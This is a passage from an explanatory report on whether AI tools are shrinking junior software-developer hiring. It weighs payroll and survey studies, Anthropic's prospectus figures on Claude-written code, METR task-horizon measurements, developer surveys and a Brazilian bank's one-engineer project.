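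Remote work might also discourage junior hiring even when no jobs move abroad, because beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't in the room. In a study by Lambert and Schindler based on online professional profiles and job ads, remote work explained the fall in junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in data, and it remains unresolved.

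In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affected all of a company's staff alike. In this comparison, the decline for young people in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline, and attribute the fall in the number of young developers to "various factors."

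If AI reduced the number of young developers, the effect more plausibly began in 2024 than in 2022, because few companies used the tools at first. Voss thinks agents caused the decline, since it was fastest in 2024 and early 2025. But interactive agents arrived only in early 2025, so if AI caused the fall in 2024, it did so through chatbots and autocomplete, or through managers' expectations.

### The researchers' own doubts

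Adjusting for degrees cuts the gap by about half, and no other adjustment reduces it greatly. Graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the effects of education and AI exposure are hard to separate. The adjustment may remove an effect unrelated to AI, if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

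The lower end may be more relevant for developers, because most of them have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young people fell overall, and the more exposed jobs did only slightly worse than the less exposed ones. Many young graduates are struggling, whatever they studied. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Voss puts the rate for computer science graduates at 6.1%.

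A second doubt is that the decline began before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office work survived the lockdowns better. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment in exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not have done.

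National surveys show a much smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, shows young people's employment growing 2 points less in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The interval runs from 6 points less to 1 point more. The ADP gap over the same period was 13 points. Changes in how the bureau weights its answers explain part of the difference. ADP's clients also tend to be larger companies, so some young people may have found similar work at small new firms.

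The ADP records and the survey differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. The finding is therefore better supported for these industries than for the economy as a whole.

The comparison within companies has also become less reliable. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the results still pointed the same way but depended more on how they did the analysis. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the August revision, acknowledges that this raises questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

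Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. For each standard deviation increase in how often people in an occupation hand over the task, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points more slowly. The effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with the model, young people's employment showed no such decline, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but offshoring might, because tasks that people readily hand to Claude are probably also easy for companies to send abroad.

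### Do companies that use AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is the cause, the fall in junior hiring should be larger at companies that use it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes two studies with conflicting results.

Using American résumés and job ads, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI, compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Companies also increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their ads for junior positions. This is hard to attribute to interest rates or taxes, since neither gives an employer a reason to drop those particular tasks.

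Companies choose whether to adopt AI, however, and early adopters may be those that hired the most juniors in 2021 and had the most overhiring to correct. Adopters can also take on fewer beginners while growing overall. SIEPR cites a study of companies that bought AI services, whose employment grew by 10% in the next two years.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to government employment records. The number of young workers in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but it fell whether or not employers encouraged the use of AI. According to Voss, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1% in the first version of the study. SIEPR reports that AI changed what the Danish workers did all day, but not yet their employment, hours or pay.

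The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause. If employment of young Danes is falling equally at companies that promote AI and those that don't, something common to both is probably responsible. Encouragement is a rough measure of use, though, since staff can use ChatGPT without it. Companies that expect AI to take over junior work may also stop hiring juniors before they encourage anyone to use it. Neither point explains why the American study did find a difference between companies.

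### Fewer students

Undergraduate enrollment in US computing programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, while undergraduate enrollment in all subjects rose slightly, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from colleges. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing fields until recently. Press coverage links the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs, but enrollment data don't include students' reasons.

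Falling enrollment can't explain why companies employ fewer young developers. Most of the missing undergraduates would have graduated in 2028 or later. The number of new graduates was probably still rising between 2022 and 2025, so each opening had more applicants. The fall in young developers therefore seems more likely to come from a lack of demand.

Demand for young developers will be harder to judge from about 2028, when there will be fewer graduates to hire and the number of young developers could fall even if companies want more of them. Companies that still recruit beginners may then find them scarce. Voss reports that IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring, in jobs with more customer contact and less coding, whereas Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year.

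### Has the way in narrowed before?

Earlier programming tools, such as COBOL, mostly made it easier to start programming, and in the 1970s Philip Kraft worried about older programmers, not beginners. New tools eliminated jobs such as coding clerk and keypunch operator for experienced workers as well as beginners. But the early statistics rarely separate beginners from other workers, so a temporary squeeze on beginners could have gone unrecorded.

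Crane and Soto tested their method on bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from 1980. Economists often cite this as proof that automation need not destroy jobs. Crane and Soto calculate that the number would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff. Programmer employment since 2022 has followed a similar pattern, growing slowly instead of collapsing. The comparison provides no information about beginners because it doesn't divide tellers by age.

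The nearest case within software is the job title "computer programmer," which young people had largely stopped taking by 2014. They were entering the field as web developers and software developers instead. Voss thinks the entry point has moved again. He argues that the new developers he predicted are marketing managers and teachers who build programs with AI and keep their old job titles. The website builder Lovable, for example, says 60% of its users are not developers. This supports the discontinuity view's claim about who can program. But building programs this way doesn't replace the junior job, in which beginners gradually learned to judge code while a senior colleague reviewed theirs for years.

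IT employment growth has also slowed in the past for reasons unrelated to new tools. After the internet boom collapsed, the number of IT workers grew only as fast as the labor force for a decade, then growth picked up again. If the current slowdown is a similar slump, hiring of young developers should recover along with demand. Job ads for developers on Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, reached their lowest point in May 2025, and by June 2026 had risen for 13 months in a row.

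So far, the payroll records show at most a slower decline. ADP Research reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that it was 3% lower in July, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 in such jobs was 2.1% lower.

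## What developers and AI companies report about their own work

Payroll records show whom companies hire, but not what work those people do. Most of the evidence about the work itself comes from developers and their employers. The strongest claims that AI marks a break in the profession come from the companies that sell the tools, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

### Who writes Anthropic's code

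Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator in October 2026 for a planned public share sale. The company stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't show how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also warns investors that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures.

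Anthropic's earlier article, *When AI builds itself*, uses a clearer definition and credits Claude with over 80% of the lines merged into production code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. When Anthropic's leaders spoke of 90% or more, they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

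| Anthropic's figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production code and traced to Claude |
| Over 90% | September 2026 | "Contributions" to the company's code, undefined |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
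| 4 times | March 2026 | Median employee's estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI |
| 26% | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude led, as rated by Claude |

Either code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures count different things. By the later figure, engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 90% of it, the other 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to write that much themselves. So either Claude's share was well above 90%, or the total includes a lot of code from other automatic tools.

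Even if the share of code written by AI were known exactly, it would be a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. If coding takes 30 of every 100 hours and AI writes 90% of the lines instantly, a team works only about 1.4 times as fast. The gain may be even smaller if AI mostly adds code that would not otherwise have been written. If developers write the same 1,000 lines by hand as before and AI generates 9,000 more for charts and throwaway scripts, AI's share is again 90%, but the original work goes no faster. This argument appears in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, along with a guess that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive.

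Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Research also involves waiting for experiments to run, so AI speeds up writing software more than it speeds up research.

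The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate their speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the estimate. Its author guesses that speeding up people's work fivefold would double the pace of AI progress, so a fourfold gain should have been noticeable. Anthropic thinks doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it has observed. Because these estimates differ so much, the pace of research can't confirm or refute what the staff reported.

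Some of the gain is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The company would be unlikely to have spent that much of an engineer's time on these errors, so the fixes were useful but probably worth less than four years' salary.

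Anthropic has an obvious interest in these figures. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, a total of roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, so investors will take the share of code Claude writes as a sign that the plan is working. US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is a good reason to believe that the 90% is accurate by some definition, though a company can still choose a flattering one.

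### Claude's rating of Claude's work

The 26% figure is more relevant to the question of a break in the profession, because it is meant to measure who leads the work. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-step scale from no AI to full autonomy.

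Anthropic describes Claude as leading work when it operates at the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but no work was fully autonomous.

Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the scale. If Claude was already doing nearly half of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could push all of them over the threshold at about the same time. Claude also rated its own contribution, and it relied on written records, which probably contain more about running experiments than about the conversations in which people decided what to try.

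Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment, which matters more for the continuity view, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making the decisions. Researchers at the company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models each session up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the person's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researchers had picked moments when the person chose badly, they repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. In those cases, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

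So by spring 2026 Claude could often improve on a colleague's mistakes but rarely on their good decisions. Its code review is also useful but limited. An automatic Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic, and the company calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human review has become a bottleneck there, as elsewhere.

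Outsiders can check little of this. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

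### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90% of the world's code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all code within a year. The Information recalled the 90% forecast after its deadline had passed.

The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong for the world as a whole. In February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of commits on GitHub, so other AI tools would have had to write another 86% for the forecast to be true even then. Anthropic, which uses Claude as heavily as anyone, traced just over 80% of its merged code to Claude in May 2026 and claimed over 90% that September, a year after the deadline. It may have reached 90% earlier if scripts and experiments count.

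By mid-2026, less than a year after Amodei's deadline, AI may have been making the share of commits he forecast. Anthropic reports that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in all of 2025 but was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a rate of 14 billion a year. If people were still making no more than a billion a year, machines made over 90% of the new commits. This is a very rough inference, because a script can commit a trivial change every few minutes and many companies keep their code outside GitHub.

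Amodei expected AI's share of code to grow faster than it did, and that share turned out to matter less than it seemed in 2025. The number of software developers in the United States kept growing as AI wrote more of the code.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR also measures models directly. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. For the best models this was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long in a year. That spring, Anthropic had cited a doubling every four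 months, compared with every seven months previously.

Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. This is the best evidence that AI differs from earlier tools in its rate of improvement, because most of the gain from compilers came just once.

But a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a model can do any three days of a developer's work. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who had worked on the system for years might need far less than 27 hours. The tasks also come with a clear description and a way to check the answer, so nobody has to find out what a customer meant or whether the job is worth doing.

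Success half the time is also a low standard when each task depends on the one before. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody checks the results, the chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 1,024. If someone can tell at once whether each attempt worked, the model can finish the project in about two attempts per task. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which won't be true if the model has misunderstood the task. So a longer time horizon is worth most to people who can check long pieces of work, and checking the result of a three-day task may itself take hours. Kinniment and colleagues do report progress on tasks that are hard to score, where checking is the main difficulty.

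### What developers say in surveys

In large surveys, developers report heavy use of AI tools but limited trust in them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 people in mid-2025. About half of the professional developers used AI tools every day, but 46% of all respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy, while 33% trusted it. Experienced developers were the most wary. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that the tools produce solutions that are almost right, and 45% complained that debugging AI's code takes longer.

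DORA, a research program at Google that studies how companies deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 people the same summer. Ninety percent used AI at work, typically for about two hours a day, and over 80% thought it had made them more productive. About 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Teams that used more AI released more software but had more trouble with the releases, which fits the other evidence that checking hasn't kept up.

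Developers can use AI tools often without trusting them much, just as people use search engines without believing every result. A developer who checks everything may still save time, but the surveys can't measure how much, because people badly misjudge their own speed. The results may also be biased, since respondents chose to answer and Google sells AI coding tools.

The answers also date from when interactive agents were only a few months old, before the models that changed Karpathy's mind. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That figure covers only people who chose the tool, whereas DORA's two hours a day covers AI users of every kind, so comparing them would exaggerate the change. Still, trusting an agent that runs for half the working week is different from trusting a tool that suggests the next line.

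### Juniors, seniors and who is in charge

Interviews can show how people work with agents, which surveys mostly miss. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied 20 engineers in three stages. First, five senior engineers gave examples of knowledge that is hard to put into words and chose the best one for a debugging exercise. Ten juniors, each with no more than a year of full-time work, then had 30 minutes to repair a web application with Cursor. The researchers had hidden the application's error messages, because real faults often give no warning. Finally, five other seniors read the juniors' code and prompts.

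Feng and colleagues studied agency, meaning who makes each decision and who has to answer for it. They found that company rules about which tools people may use, and how, determined much of this before personal preference played a part. On familiar work, juniors and seniors both gave the AI small, specific tasks and accepted or rejected the results. On unfamiliar work, seniors used AI for ideas or minor tasks, while juniors tended either to rely on the agent too much or to avoid it out of caution. Juniors also had little intuition for correcting the agent when it was wrong.

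Juniors still asked colleagues about the wider context but took basic questions to AI. Several felt like impostors and took little satisfaction in their finished work. The change affects experienced staff as well. Anthropic quotes one employee who used to ask colleagues for small favors, such as help with a script, and now asks Claude. The employee wrote that this is faster, but that "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration."

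Feng and colleagues propose that when a senior reviews a junior's code, the junior should explain the most important instructions they gave the agent. The reviewer would then see how the junior thought, which finished code no longer shows. This would also add work for senior reviewers, who are already the bottleneck.

The study suggests what to look for, but it is weaker evidence of how common it is. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn and personal referrals. No senior attempted the debugging exercise, so the contrast between juniors and seniors rests largely on what they said about themselves. All ten juniors had jobs, so the study left out the beginners whom companies didn't hire, who account for most of the change in the payroll data.

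### One engineer in place of four

The clearest reported case of AI shrinking a team comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets people without an account sign documents electronically. The bank had planned for four engineers to build it in 18 weeks. In August and September 2025, one engineer with AI agents built it in nine weeks, using an eighth of the planned engineer-weeks.

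The engineer used one agent to work out requirements and another to write detailed specifications covering nine code repositories. The engineer reviewed the code for business rules piece by piece as an agent wrote it. An autonomous agent wrote the routine parts, such as connections between systems. The engineer accepted 90% of the generated code at first review with at most minor changes. Testers found one defect before release, and none had turned up afterwards. Staff costs were 60,000 reais instead of the planned 492,000, and the AI tools cost another 5,000 to 7,000.

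Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to fewer handoffs, not faster coding. In an ordinary team, an engineer might wait days to meet with a security or design specialist about a question they could settle with an agent in minutes. Earlier tools did little to reduce this delay, which isn't part of the coding share in Amdahl's law. If the result holds up elsewhere, AI could save time in stages that the continuity view expects to stay slow.

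The engineer's output rose, but each small piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to go live because it had to wait for test windows and an accessibility specialist's approval. So the one-person team depended on other people, whose time isn't included in the cost comparison.

The savings are uncertain. The baseline is a plan, and nobody knows whether four engineers would have needed all 18 weeks. An engineer on the project also collected the data, and three of the paper's five authors work for the bank. Some of the effort figures can't be right. The paper reports 2.2 hours of effort per unit of complexity, or almost 2,000 hours for the project's 890 units, which is about 220 a week for one person. Another table gives 0.46 hours per unit, or about 45 a week, which is believable.

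A bank is also more likely to publish a success than a failure, and this project suited the method. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems, and could recognize bad output. When a specification left out how an older system behaved, the agents wrote code that broke that system's rules, and repairing it took longer than writing a full specification would have. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that AI multiplies an experienced engineer's output and doesn't replace team members. Yet the project did without three of the four people planned, and they note that agents already cover what a junior teammate would have contributed.

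They don't recommend one-person teams. If the engineer had fallen ill or resigned, nobody else would have understood the system, which is the loss Naur warned about. They suggest two engineers who check how each other directs the agents, plus a product specialist shared among several such pairs. The bank hasn't tested that arrangement, and the paper doesn't explain how the next engineers would gain eight years of experience.
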